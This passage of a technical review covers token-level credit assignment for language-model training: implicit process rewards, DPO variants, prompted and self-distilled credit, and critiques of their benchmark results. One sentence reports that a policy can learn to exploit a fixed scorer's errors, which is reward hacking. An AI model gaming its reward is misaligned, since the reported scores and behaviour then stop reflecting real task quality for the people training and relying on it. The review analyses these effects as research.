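They do report results for the summed score. Searching for a response with a high probability under the DPO model is equivalent to searching for one with a high reward, once the penalty is included. On 256 test posts, a search that kept five candidate summaries at a time raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, by 10–15%. Wider searches gave much longer summaries and lower win rates. These results support using the total as a guide to quality, at least under mild optimization, but they don't support any particular way of dividing it among the tokens.

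### Process rewards from outcome labels

Preference pairs are not essential. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, train the scorer on single responses with a label $l$, which is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The response's score is $r(y)=\sum_t r_t$, and the loss is ordinary cross-entropy:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} = -\,l\log\sigma(r(y)) - (1-l)\log\big(1-\sigma(r(y))\big).$$

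The credit of a reasoning step is the sum over its tokens. Yuan and colleagues call the result an implicit process reward model, because it scores steps although nobody labeled any. Their justification is an identity for the running total:

$$q_t=\sum_{i\le t} r_i = \beta\log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r(y)/\beta}\,\big|\,y_{\le t}\big].$$

The expectation is over all the ways the reference model might finish the response. For large $\beta$ the running total approaches the average final score, and for small $\beta$ it approaches the highest. The usual alternative, Math-Shepherd, estimates a step's value from sampled continuations.

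The identity follows from the fact that probabilities sum to one. Like the advantage equation, it holds for any scorer, trained or not, so it does not guarantee that the final score tracks correctness.

The same arithmetic limits what cross-entropy training can achieve. If the reference model solves a problem with probability $p$, the average score over its correct responses cannot exceed $\beta\log(1/p)$. Yuan and colleagues use $\beta=0.05$, so on a problem with $p=0.45$ the limit is 0.04, which corresponds to a 51% chance of being correct under the loss. Training can raise the scores of responses in its dataset far above that limit, but it cannot raise the average over all correct responses above it. Scores for wrong responses have no lower limit, so the scorer can still rank responses well if training lowers those scores.

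Credit from a trained model and its reference ranks responses fairly well. Yuan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 33,000 math problems with eight responses each. They then had the scorer choose among 4, 16 or 64 responses from three generators, one of which was the same Llama model before training, judging each response by its lowest-scoring step. Average accuracy on 500 competition problems was 50.4% for a scorer trained with DPO, 48.4% for one trained with cross-entropy, and 47.8% for their version of Math-Shepherd, which needed about 39 times as much computation as the cross-entropy scorer. Always taking the first response would give 39.1% on average.

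The untrained Llama model's plain log-probabilities, with no reference subtracted, reached 45.8%, so more than half of the total gain did not require the log-ratio. Removing the reference from the trained scorer also reduced accuracy little or not at all. Picking the best of several responses is therefore a weak test of whether the ratio divides credit correctly between tokens.

Training a model as a scorer can also make it a much worse policy, which is another reason to use separate models for the two roles. The Llama model solved 45.2% of the problems before training, but only 25.8% after DPO and 28.6% after cross-entropy. The only variant that improved as a policy was trained with a preference loss called KTO. It solved 46.6% of the problems but was the worst scorer of the four.

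*AgentRM* (2025) applies the same ratio to the steps of agents, models that act in an environment over many turns. It replaces the right-or-wrong label with the environment's measure of progress and fits the score to that measure by minimizing squared error, using 16 attempts per task.

In 2025, Cui and colleagues introduced PRIME (Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards), which uses the implicit process reward in reinforcement learning. The scorer can keep learning while the policy trains, because the verifier already produces the outcome labels. This matters because, as Gao and colleagues explain, a fixed scorer must score responses increasingly unlike its training data as the policy changes, and the policy can learn to exploit its errors. Frequent updates keep the scorer current, but they don't settle how to divide credit for the outcome among the tokens.

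### Changing the DPO loss itself

Two recent methods use the log-ratio inside DPO, so that the policy and the scorer are the same model. Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Se-DPO*, multiply each token's term by a weight $c_t$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Se-DPO}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\sum_t c_t^{w}r_t^{w}-\sum_t c_t^{l}r_t^{l}\Big),$$

where $w$ marks the preferred response and $l$ the rejected one. Ordinary DPO has $c_t=1$ throughout.

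The weights come from an argument about noise. Suppose each $r_t$ is a true token reward $r_t^*$ plus independent noise with variance $\sigma_t^2$. The weights that minimize the noise in the total, while keeping $\sum_t c_t|r_t^*|$ fixed, are proportional to $|r_t^*|/\sigma_t^2$. Neither $|r_t^*|$ nor $\sigma_t^2$ is observable, so Zhao and colleagues substitute the size of the current log-ratio for $|r_t^*|$ and the reference model's entropy for $\sigma_t^2$. Some evidence supports using entropy, which had a rank correlation of 0.86 with how much a token's credit fluctuated during training. A tiny neural network turns the two numbers into a weight, and a normalization keeps the average weight in each response at 1. The first 4% of training uses uniform weights.

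On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with preferences from one automatic annotator, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of open-ended instructions, rose from 40.8% with DPO to 50.6% with the method. On Arena-Hard, a harder set of prompts, it rose from 36.2% to 43.3%. The AlpacaEval responses were about a fifth longer, but a length-corrected comparison still gave 47.4% against 38.2%. The score on MT-Bench, which rates responses from 1 to 10, fell from 8.2 to 6.9. In a run with a different annotator, the method scored above 9 on writing and role-play but only 3.9 on math and 4.5 on reasoning. This is a poor pattern for a method meant to find decisive tokens, because single tokens decide the outcome most often in math.

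The weighting is also somewhat circular, because the weighting network trains on the same preference loss as the policy. It learns whichever weights best separate the training pairs, and a token that merely tends to occur in preferred responses can separate them as well as a token that caused the preference.

Ji and Wan (2026), in *TLRS-DPO*, look only at rejected responses. They treat a token there as risky if the policy makes it more likely than the reference does. With $s_t$ as the log-ratio before scaling by $\beta$, the risk is $\rho_t=g(s_t)$, where $g$ is a function that never goes below zero. The method selects tokens whose risk is unusually high for that response,

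$$\rho_t \ \ge\ \operatorname{median}(\rho)+\kappa\cdot\operatorname{median}\big|\rho-\operatorname{median}(\rho)\big|,$$

and adds their average risk to the DPO loss, with a coefficient that grows during training. The constant $\kappa$ sets how strict the selection is.

Ji and Wan suggest two functions for $g$. One replaces negative values with zero, which can make the selection stop filtering tokens without any error. DPO tends to lower the probability of rejected responses, and once more than half of a response's tokens have negative log-ratios, both medians are zero. The threshold is then also zero, and every token passes it. Only tokens with a positive log-ratio add to the penalty, but averaging over the whole response dilutes their effect. The other function, a smooth version that stays above zero, avoids this.

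Ji and Wan report that their method reached 67.5% accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, compared with 58.3% for DPO. When they flipped 20% of the preference labels, their AlpacaEval win rate fell by 2.9%, compared with 8.7% for DPO. On a subset of GSM8K, removing the token scores lowered accuracy from 80.7% to 75.1%, so the scores do seem to help. The reported fall in average risk isn't evidence that they help, because the loss penalizes risk directly. The gains are also hard to compare with those of Zhao and colleagues, because the DPO baseline's AlpacaEval win rate is 62.8% in this paper and 40.8% in Zhao and colleagues' Llama experiment.

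These methods treat a positive log-ratio differently. Suppose training has made "The" more likely because preferred responses often open with it. Reinforced Token Optimization would reward the word. Se-DPO would tend to give it more weight, since its weights depend on the size of the log-ratio but not its sign. TLRS-DPO could penalize it in a rejected response. Each method might still improve a benchmark, but at most one of them can be giving the word the correct credit.

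### Does the ranking of tokens settle?

The tokens a scorer ranks as most important can change substantially during training, which suggests that the log-ratio does not measure a stable property of the data. In a run with low-rank adapters, which train a small set of added weights, Zhao and colleagues compared the top 20% of tokens by learned credit early in training with the top 20% at the end. The overlap was 33.6%. Two random selections of that size would overlap by 20%, so the early ranking contained little information about the final one. Ranking tokens by the size of the raw log-ratio gave an overlap of 56% in a separate DPO run on 2,000 examples.

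Some instability is inevitable because the scorer starts as an exact copy of the reference. Every log-ratio is zero at the start, and the first differences are mostly noise. Zhao and colleagues conclude that credit has to change as the model does. They also suggest that an earlier finding, that log-ratios give too much importance to punctuation and line breaks, reflects this early stage and not a lasting defect.

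The measurements fit that account but don't establish it. The rank correlation with the final credit climbs from 0.493 to 1.0, but the last value is the final ranking compared with itself. Rankings also settle in any run whose learning rate decays toward zero, whether or not they settle on the right tokens. Zhao and colleagues also report that weights frozen after the first 4% of training barely beat DPO, with 41.2% on AlpacaEval 2, but those weights come from the stage when the signal is noisiest. Frozen weights from a finished DPO run would be a fairer comparison, and training twice on different data would show whether the final ranking is reproducible. For now, credit from an early checkpoint is best avoided.

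### Reliance on surface tokens

A more basic criticism is that the log-ratio is a bad way to read a reward out of a language model, however long the model trains. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares two designs that can share the same starting model, data and loss. An *implicit* reward model scores a response by its summed log-ratio. An *explicit* one adds a scoring head, a single vector $u$, and scores the response by the inner product $\langle u, h_{x,y}\rangle$, where $h_{x,y}$ is the model's internal representation of the prompt and response.

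The argument is easiest to follow with one-word responses and frozen representations. The final layer of a language model holds one vector per vocabulary token, and a token's raw score is the inner product of its vector with the representation of the preceding text. Suppose the model gives "Yes", "Sure", "No" and "Nope" probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and a training pair prefers "Yes" to "No". A small update raises the raw score of "Yes" by one unit and lowers that of "No" by one unit. It leaves the vectors of the other two words alone. After renormalization, the log-probabilities change, per unit, by

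$$\text{Yes: }+0.8,\qquad \text{No: }-1.2,\qquad \text{Sure: }-0.2,\qquad \text{Nope: }-0.2.$$

"Sure" loses exactly as much as "Nope", so the implicit reward model cannot distinguish them, however long training continues. Razin and colleagues prove more generally that, under these conditions, an implicit reward model ranks responses made of unseen tokens with an accuracy of exactly 0.5. The explicit model can do better because the representation of "Sure" is probably close to that of "Yes", in which case raising the score of "Yes" also raises the score of "Sure".

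With longer responses, the result can be worse than a tie. The effect of a preferred response on an unseen one is a sum over all pairs of their positions, with each pair weighted by how similar the preceding texts are. A pair contributes positively when the tokens are identical and the preceding texts are similar. The contribution is often negative when the tokens differ but each would fit well in the other's place, typically because they are synonyms, since they then compete for the same probability. Training the model to prefer one way of agreeing can therefore lower the reward for another.

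Razin and colleagues showed how large the effect can be in a controlled experiment. They trained both kinds of reward model to prefer four responses that agree with a statement over four that disagree, and repeated this with four language models and three random seeds. Both kinds ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models still scored 100%, but the implicit models scored about 2%. Guessing would score 50%, so the implicit models had learned to rank the paraphrases in nearly the reverse order, almost always preferring the response that disagreed.

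The larger experiments used six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. These are the average accuracies:

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat preferences | New chat examples | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat preferences | The same, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat preferences | Math and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Math preferences | New examples from the same set | 97.1% | 97.2% |
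| Math preferences | Math from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Math preferences | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The fifth row is the most damaging for token credit in reasoning tasks, because the implicit models fell to near chance when the data came from a different source, even though it was still math. The chat results are less clear-cut. With paraphrasing and translation, the explicit models lost 8.7 points and the implicit ones only 4.4, so the gap narrowed, though the theory might suggest it would widen. Razin and colleagues' explanation is that even new chat examples differ from the training data mainly in wording, which would put the implicit models at a disadvantage from the start. The implicit models also did better by 10 points when moving from chat to math and code, which Razin and colleagues leave to future work to explain.

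They also tested a rival explanation, that implicit models do worse because they have to learn to write good responses as well as recognize them. They trained both kinds of model to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. The implicit models reached 99.3% accuracy on new examples, slightly above the explicit ones, even though they could not generate a single correct route.

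The theory assumes frozen representations, and its exact result also assumes one-token responses, but the experiments drop both restrictions. The tests all rank whole responses rather than tokens, but a response's score is the sum of its token credits. If these sums reverse the correct ranking on paraphrases, many of the token credits must be wrong too.

### Training the ratio on every prefix

Gao and colleagues accept much of this criticism but defend the log-ratio itself. In their view the fault lies in how developers train it. The usual losses constrain only the total for a finished response, and then training algorithms use the scores of unfinished ones, which nothing has taught the scorer to get right. Their alternative keeps the ratio and applies the outcome label $l$ at every position. With $\bar v_t=\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i\le t}r_i$ as the average credit so far, the loss is

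$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[l\log\sigma(\bar v_t-m)+(1-l)\log\big(1-\sigma(\bar v_t+m)\big)\Big],$$

where the margin $m$ pushes successful and failed responses further apart. An opening from which the policy succeeds 70% of the time will carry the label 1 in about 70% of the samples that contain it. Without the margin, and with enough unfiltered samples, $\sigma(\bar v_t)$ would therefore approach the chance of success.

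This raised the average $F_1$ score of Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, to 39.1 on ProcessBench, a test of finding the faulty step in a solution. A DPO-trained scorer got 27.8 and the implicit process reward model 25.4. The three scorers were much closer at choosing the best of several complete responses, scoring 28.1%, 25.1% and 26.3% respectively. A scorer can evidently be adequate at ranking responses but poor at locating errors. Most of the evidence for implicit rewards comes from ranking responses, so it should count for little when judging them for token credit. In GRPO training, replacing the DPO-trained scorer with the new one raised average accuracy from 14.0% to 16.3%.

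Even with the new loss, a token that doesn't change the chance of success can get positive or negative credit. Suppose $\bar v_t$ is 0.5 after 100 tokens, so the running total is 50. If the next token is neutral, the average should stay at 0.5, which requires a total of 50.5. Gao and colleagues take a token's credit from the change in the total, so this token gets 0.5. In a response that is going badly, the same token would get negative credit. Gao and colleagues caution that the change in the total is not a difference in success probability, and they use it alongside the verifier's reward for the finished response.

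## Credit from contrasting contexts or contrasting training data

Besides comparing a preference-trained scorer with its frozen reference, developers can compute a log-ratio by giving one model two opposite instructions, fitting one model to good responses and another to bad ones, or having a model re-score its own response after seeing the answer. The subtraction is the same in each case, but the credit measures something different. With opposite instructions, it measures whether a token suits a better answer more than a worse one. With two fitted models, it measures whether the token is more typical of preferred responses than of rejected ones. With re-scoring, it measures whether the model would still write the token if it knew the answer.

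### Opposite instructions

T-REG, the method of Zhou and colleagues, needs no extra training. It shows the reference model a question and an answer, and asks for a rewrite that stays close to the original. One prompt asks for a better version (helpful, correct, coherent, concise) and the other for a worse one (unhelpful, incorrect, incoherent, verbose). The model never writes either version. The software scores the original answer as if it were the rewrite, so two forward passes give every token's credit:

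$$\hat r_t=\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p^{\text{better}}_t}{p^{\text{worse}}_t}\right)-\frac12=\frac{p^{\text{better}}_t}{p^{\text{better}}_t+p^{\text{worse}}_t}-\frac12,$$

where $p^{\text{better}}_t$ and $p^{\text{worse}}_t$ are the token's probabilities under the two prompts. A token with probabilities of 0.30 and 0.10 gets +0.25, and no token can go beyond ±0.5.

Both prompts contain the whole answer, so the model can mostly copy it, and the two probabilities should differ mainly where a reviser would change something. The credit can therefore flag only mistakes the model can recognize. It also reflects both correctness and style, so a harmless filler phrase may get negative credit because it fits the verbose version better.

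T-REG adds this credit to DPO's loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}-\alpha\, w\sum_t \beta\,\hat r_t\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t),$$

with the sum running over both responses of a pair. The factor $w$ is the one that already scales DPO's gradient, and it is largest for pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly. A token of the preferred response therefore gets an upward push of $\beta w(1+\alpha\hat r_t)$, and a token of the rejected response a downward push of $\beta w(1-\alpha\hat r_t)$. Zhou and colleagues try values of $\alpha$ up to 0.5, so the credit changes a push by at most a quarter and never reverses it.

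With T-REG instead of DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 47.0% to 50.8%, and its win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 35.9% to 40.3%. Gemma-2-9B-it gained only 1.4 and 1.6 points, and its Arena-Hard win rate was higher with Reinforced Token Optimization (63.1%) than with T-REG (60.2%). When Zhou and colleagues replaced the prompted credit with the log-ratios of a DPO model, the Llama scores fell to 49.8% and 36.9%. Prompting therefore seems able to match or beat a trained scorer as a source of credit. But these scores are for whole responses, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they checked the token credit itself only by looking at examples.

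### Where a prompt changes the probabilities

In *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, Blair and Larson (2025) ran a small numerical test of prompted credit. They wanted a language model prompted with a person's opinion to represent that person while an algorithm wrote a joint statement token by token. This requires the prompt to affect mainly the words that the opinion concerns.

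They gave Llama 3.1 8B either a user profile, such as "morning", or an empty one. The model scored two versions of a text, one in which the user is going to have spaghetti and one with pancakes instead. For each token, Blair and Larson computed the log-ratio $\ell_j$ between the two profiles, then how much it changed between the two texts:

$$D_j=\big|\ell_j^{\text{spaghetti}}-\ell_j^{\text{pancakes}}\big|.$$

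Blair and Larson expressed each $D_j$ as a Z-score, the number of standard deviations above the text's average. In four pairs of texts with five altered words in total, the largest values fell on the altered words. These scores ranged from 1.78, for "beach" against "mountains" with a profile of someone in a cold climate, to 4.26 for the breakfast example. They report the same pattern in further examples, some with Gemma 2 9B.

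The test shows that a prompt can change the probability of the word it concerns without any training. But the test was not hard to pass, because every token before the altered word has the same preceding text in both versions, so its $D_j$ is exactly zero. The later tokens are also the same words in both versions, although their preceding text differs. The test used only four hand-picked pairs, so it doesn't provide an error rate.

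A bigger limitation is that the second subtraction removes any credit that the profile gives a word in both versions. Suppose the "morning" profile raised the log-probability of "I am going to" by 2 whatever the user then ate. The phrase would have a $D_j$ of zero and look harmless, but a training method that uses $\ell_j$ would reward it. The test therefore cannot rule out credit for common words. It also does not quite test the reward in Blair and Larson's algorithm, which is the log-probability under the prompted model with no reference subtracted.

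### Models fitted to good and bad responses

A prompt relies on what the model has already learned about good answers. With preference data, developers can instead fit one model, $\pi^+$, to good responses and another, $\pi^-$, to bad ones. *TIS-DPO* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways to obtain $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$: opposite system prompts ("You are a harmless Assistant" and "You are a harmful Assistant"), separate ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred and the rejected responses, and DPO run once with the true labels and once with the labels swapped.

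The ratio is clearest when it comes from fine-tuning one model on preferred responses and another on rejected ones. If the models matched the true distributions of these responses, a token's log-ratio would be how much the token changes the log-odds that the response is preferred. It would be zero for a word that is equally likely at that point in both kinds of response. In practice, the models score the responses they were trained on, so a large ratio may partly reflect memorized wording.

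TIS-DPO turns the ratio into a fixed weight on each token's term in the DPO loss:

$$w_t=\exp\!\Big(\mu\cdot\mathrm{clamp}\Big(\log\frac{\pi^+(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi^-(y_t\mid s_t)},\,-0.5,\,1.5\Big)\Big),$$

with $\mu=1$ for the preferred response and $\mu=-1$ for the rejected one. The weights range from 0.61 to 4.48 in preferred responses and from 0.22 to 1.65 in rejected ones. They are always positive, so the preference label still decides whether a token goes up or down.

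Results depended heavily on how the developers made the pair. With Mistral-7B and the PKU-SafeRLHF preference data, an automatic judge rated 81.2% of responses safe after DPO. The figure was 80.1% with weights from opposite prompts, 93.6% with weights from fine-tuned models, and 98.7% with weights from the two DPO models. Liu and colleagues suggest that prompts failed because other systems had written the responses, which made the model's probabilities for them unreliable. When LLaMA2-7B generated the training data itself, the prompted weights reached 68.3%, compared with 49.8% for DPO and 81.3% for weights from two DPO models. T-REG's success fits this explanation, since its training responses came from the reference model. Prompted credit seems best reserved for text that the model wrote itself.

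The evidence that the weights fall on the right tokens is weaker. Random weights gave 21% safe responses, compared with 74.9% for equal weights. But Liu and colleagues drew the random weights from between −0.5 and 1.5, so about a quarter would have been negative and reversed the update, which is a different kind of damage from misplaced credit. The main results may also contain a copying error. For LLaMA2-7B, all eight safety, helpfulness and quality scores of the prompted version are identical to those of another baseline.

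*Critical Tokens Matter* (Lin et al., 2024) applies the idea to reasoning with a method called cDPO. The method trains one model on correct solutions and another on incorrect ones, then compares their probabilities to find the tokens that made a solution go wrong. These tokens get more weight in a token-level version of DPO. If the two models fit well, a wrong number should get most of its negative credit where it first appears, because both models assign high probability to repeating it after that.

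Methods of this kind require training two extra models before the main training run. These models also go out of date if the policy's responses later change.

### An informed-context update, step by step

Adding information to the policy's prompt avoids the need for the extra models. Two methods from January 2026 made this approach popular. On-policy self-distillation (OPSD), from Siyan Zhao and colleagues, adds a worked solution. Self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), from Hübotter and colleagues, adds an earlier successful attempt or feedback from the environment, such as an error message. Both methods train the policy's predictions without the added information to match its predictions with it.

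Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled RLVR* (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), kept the re-scoring but used it only to adjust GRPO's credit. We can illustrate their method, RLSD, with the four SQL queries from earlier, one of which has the table name "telefone" instead of "phone".

The policy first samples the four queries. As before, normalizing the verifier's scores gives the correct ones an advantage $A$ of +0.58 and the faulty one −1.73. The software then adds the correct answer, $z$, to the prompt and runs the model once over each finished query. It generates no new text. Subtracting the two log-probabilities of each token gives

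$$\Delta_t=\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,z,y_{<t})-\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

Training treats $\Delta_t$ as a constant, so the policy cannot improve its score by changing its informed predictions. The next step turns the difference into a weight, clips it and multiplies it by the advantage:

$$w_t=e^{\operatorname{sign}(A)\,\Delta_t},\qquad \hat A_t=A\,\big[(1-\lambda)+\lambda\,\mathrm{clip}(w_t,\,0.8,\,1.2)\big],$$

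where $\lambda$ sets how far the credit departs from uniform. These are the results for part of the faulty query, with invented probabilities and $\lambda=1$:

| Token | Without answer | With answer | $\Delta_t$ | $w_t$ | Clipped | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SELECT | 0.95 | 0.99 | +0.04 | 0.96 | 0.96 | −1.66 |
| telefone | 0.20 | 0.01 | −3.00 | 20 | 1.20 | −2.08 |
| WHERE | 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 | −1.64 |
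| 7 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1.73 |

Finally, an ordinary GRPO step updates the policy, using these credits in place of the uniform ones. In the correct queries $A$ is positive, so tokens that the answer makes more likely get more of the reward.

Clipping prevents one token from dominating the update, but it also discards most of the signal. The answer makes "telefone" twenty times less likely, yet the token's penalty rises by only 20%. The adjustment was even smaller in Yang and colleagues' experiment, because they started $\lambda$ at 0.5 and reduced it to zero over the first 50 of 200 training steps. No token's credit differed from the uniform value by more than 10%, and the last 150 steps were plain GRPO.

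They trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a model that takes text and images, with eight responses per prompt. Its average accuracy on five reasoning benchmarks was 51.5% before training, 53.9% after GRPO and 56.2% after RLSD. RLSD at 200 steps also beat GRPO at 400. It would be surprising if such a slight, temporary adjustment added about as much accuracy as GRPO itself did. The main results have no error bars, so it would take repeated runs to tell how much of the difference comes from better credit.

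### When the ratio also sets the sign

If self-distillation trains the policy to match its informed predictions by minimizing the KL divergence from them, each written token's credit is $\Delta_t$ itself, and the verifier's result has no effect. In the faulty query, "SELECT" would get +0.04 and "telefone" −3.00. This credit is better than RLSD's because it does not penalize the correct tokens.

The added answer causes problems when it shows only one of several correct solutions. Suppose a correct query uses a subquery where the reference uses a join. The informed model assigns the subquery a lower probability, so self-distillation penalizes a correct solution. RLSD would still reward those tokens, but slightly less than the others.

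Yang and colleagues also found that OPSD teaches the model to rely on information it won't have. After training, their model wrote that "the reference solution says" something, although its prompt contained no solution. Accuracy peaked within the first 10 to 20 steps and then fell, while such references became more frequent over 100 steps. They explain this by splitting the loss in two:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OPSD}}=\mathcal{L}^*+I(Y_t;Z\mid X,Y_{<t}).$$

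Training can reduce only the first part, $\mathcal{L}^*$, which is the policy's distance from the average informed prediction. The second part is the mutual information between the next token and the hidden solution $Z$.

Suppose half of the possible reference solutions begin with "Let" and half with "Suppose". The informed model assigns probability 1 to the correct first word, but an uninformed policy can do no better than 50% each, which leaves a loss of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. The gradient from this loss averages to zero, but each training example still pushes the policy toward one particular solution, so the policy can lower the loss by memorizing which solution belongs to which question. Yang and colleagues tried two narrower training targets to reduce this leakage. Using only the informed model's most likely token caused the most leakage, while using only the policy's own most likely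 token caused the least but did not eliminate it.

This is a good argument against matching the informed predictions, though the experiment doesn't isolate the sign of the credit as the cause. OPSD's learning rate, taken from its original implementation, was ten times RLSD's, which could contribute to the early peak and decline. OPSD also received complete reasoning from a much larger model, while RLSD received only the final answer. A final answer leaks less because it usually follows from the question, unlike the wording of a solution.

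In RLSD, the hidden answer still affects how much each token counts, and therefore the direction in which the combined update moves the parameters. Clipping keeps this effect small but does not remove it, so Yang and colleagues' claim that RLSD is immune to leakage seems too strong.

### The model's own solutions as context

A worked solution is not always available. Shan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Own Solutions*, therefore use a correct response from the same group. Their method, SC-GRPO, puts it in the system prompt and re-scores the other responses. For each position it computes the KL divergence between the informed and uninformed predictions over the whole vocabulary:

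$$D_t=\sum_v \pi_\theta(v\mid x,\tau,y_{<t})\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v\mid x,\tau,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})},\qquad f_t=\frac{D_t}{D_t+c},$$

where $\tau$ is the borrowed solution. GRPO's update at that position is multiplied by $f_t$. The constant $c$ is the 75th percentile of $D_t$ in the current batch, with a minimum of 0.0001, so at least three quarters of the tokens get half their usual update or less.

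A divergence can disagree with the log-ratio of the token that the policy wrote. Suppose three words have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 without the solution and 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 with it. If the policy wrote the first word, its log-ratio is zero, but the divergence is 0.42. Unlike the log-ratio, the divergence measures how much the solution matters at that position rather than whether it favors the word the policy wrote. Since $D_t$ is never negative, it also can't set the sign of an update.

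Shan and colleagues give another reason not to train the policy to match these informed predictions. When several borrowed solutions are correct, the best match is an average of the predictions they lead to, which may not correspond to any workable solution. If one solution counts the successful cases and another subtracts the failures from 1, the averaged policy could start with the first method and switch to the second halfway. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, adding a matching loss to GRPO in five ways gave scores of 34.4% to 39.1%, all below GRPO's 39.6%. Using the divergence as a weight gave 43.2%.

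Part of that gain comes from encouraging variety rather than from better credit. When every response in a group fails, GRPO provides no training signal, so SC-GRPO gives a small reward to responses that differ from another failed attempt. Without this bonus, SC-GRPO scored 41.4% on LiveCodeBench, so the weights account for about half of the improvement.

The weights also helped only in some groups. SC-GRPO applies them when at least two responses are correct and at least one is wrong. Extending them to groups with a single correct response lowered the score to 38.6%, and extending them to every group lowered it to 36.6%, below plain GRPO. The extra forward pass made training steps 13% longer on code and 2% longer on math.

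### A separate context for each reward

Many tasks have several verifiers. A text-to-SQL model, for instance, may get separate rewards for the right format, a query that runs and the right result. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (October 2026) presents MRTPO, which starts from a baseline called GDPO. GDPO normalizes each reward within the group before adding the rewards together. MRTPO then distributes each reward over the tokens separately.

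For a given reward $k$, MRTPO scores the response twice, first with the information from all the verifiers in the prompt, then without verifier $k$'s. For the executability reward, the second prompt omits the database's error message. If MRTPO instead compared the original prompt with one that added only the error message, the difference would also include the general effect of extra text. Both of MRTPO's prompts usually contain extra text, which should reduce that effect but may not remove it.

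The relevance of a token is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the two predictions. This is based on how far each distribution lies from their midpoint, and MRTPO scales it to run from 0 to 1:

$$q_{k,t}=\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{JS}\big(p^{\text{all}}_t,\;p^{\text{all but }k}_t\big)}{\ln 2}},\qquad w_{k,t}=0.5+0.5\,\frac{q_{k,t}}{\bar q_k},$$

where $\bar q_k$ is the response's average relevance. These weights average to 1, so they move credit around without changing the total. The advantage for reward $k$ is multiplied by its own weights before the rewards are combined. A well-formatted query with a wrong table name can therefore receive positive credit on its format tags and negative credit on the name. RLSD and SC-GRPO cannot do this, because they start from one advantage per response.

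All three methods leave the sign to verifiers, and their developers compared them with self-distillation, which doesn't. The scores are average accuracies or success rates in percent. The baseline is GRPO in the first three rows and GDPO in the last two:

| Task and model | Untrained | Baseline | OPSD | SDPO | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image and text reasoning, Qwen3-VL-8B | 51.5 | 53.9 | 52.5 | 52.7 | RLSD: 56.2 |
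| Math, code and agent tasks, Qwen3-8B | 17.7 | 39.4 | 19.2–20.2 | – | SC-GRPO: 47.4 |
| LiveCodeBench only, Qwen3-8B | 26.3 | 39.6 | 16.8–22.9 | 41.5 | SC-GRPO: 43.2 |
| Text-to-SQL, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 53.9 | 67.3 | 59.0 | – | MRTPO: 68.6 |
| Text-to-SQL, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 69.3 | 71.6 | 71.5 | – | MRTPO: 73.2 |

OPSD's results range from worse than no training to about as good as the baseline, so letting the ratio set the sign is risky, though not always harmful. SDPO beat GRPO on LiveCodeBench and matched SC-GRPO without the variety bonus. SDPO may have been at a disadvantage, because both comparisons gave it only successful attempts and no error messages. Keeping the verifier's sign is the safer default when a verifier exists, but the evidence comes from the developers of the competing methods.

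MRTPO provides the best evidence that it matters which tokens receive credit. Shuffling the weights within each response lowered the 7B model's text-to-SQL accuracy from 73.2% to 71.0%, slightly below GDPO. Shuffling keeps the same weights and changes only which tokens receive them, so it is a fairer control than TIS-DPO's random weights. Accuracy was 72.6% with one set of weights for all the rewards, so separate contexts account for part of the gain. Training steps took 10% to 20% longer with MRTPO.

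The largest improvements were on IFBench, a test of following instructions with unfamiliar constraints, where prompt-level accuracy rose by 2.4 and 3.2 points for the two models. The training prompts for instruction following had 5 to 13 constraints, each with its own reward. In tool calling, the final scores were close to GDPO's, but the smaller model learned much faster than it did with GDPO. After ten steps, it produced the required format in 97% of test cases, compared with 2% under GDPO.

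Constraints also allow a much larger localization test than Blair and Larson's, because each checker reads a known part of the response. MRTPO's developers took 192 responses from each of two models and removed one constraint at a time from the prompt. When a constraint required a particular closing phrase, that phrase made up 4% of the tokens but received about 40% of the total distance. Across all satisfied constraints, the checked text made up 10% of the tokens and received 28% of the distance for Qwen2.5-7B. For Qwen3-4B, it made up 12% of the tokens and received 33% of the distance.

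The signal is clearly better than uniform, but around 70% of it falls on text that the checker doesn't read. Some of that may be appropriate, since earlier words can prepare for a required phrase. For violated constraints, the share on the checked text was only 18% and 7%, partly because the missing content has no tokens of its own. The correctness reward in tool calling showed a better result. Correct and incorrect calls have function names and JSON punctuation in common, and these tokens received only about a fifth of the distance that an even spread would give them. Since MRTPO still spreads half of each advantage evenly, their correctness credit falls only to about 60% of the uniform amount.

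## How frequent tokens come to be rewarded

MRTPO gave little of its correctness credit to JSON punctuation in tool calls, but other signals give a great deal of credit to common words and punctuation. This can happen in four ways. First, errors too small to notice on any one token can add up over a long response. Second, the two distributions can differ in style, so that one favors certain words whatever the outcome. Third, a common word can be associated with success, but equally so on every problem. Fourth, a normalization step can enlarge differences that were mostly noise. All four can affect the same response, and correcting one may not correct the others.

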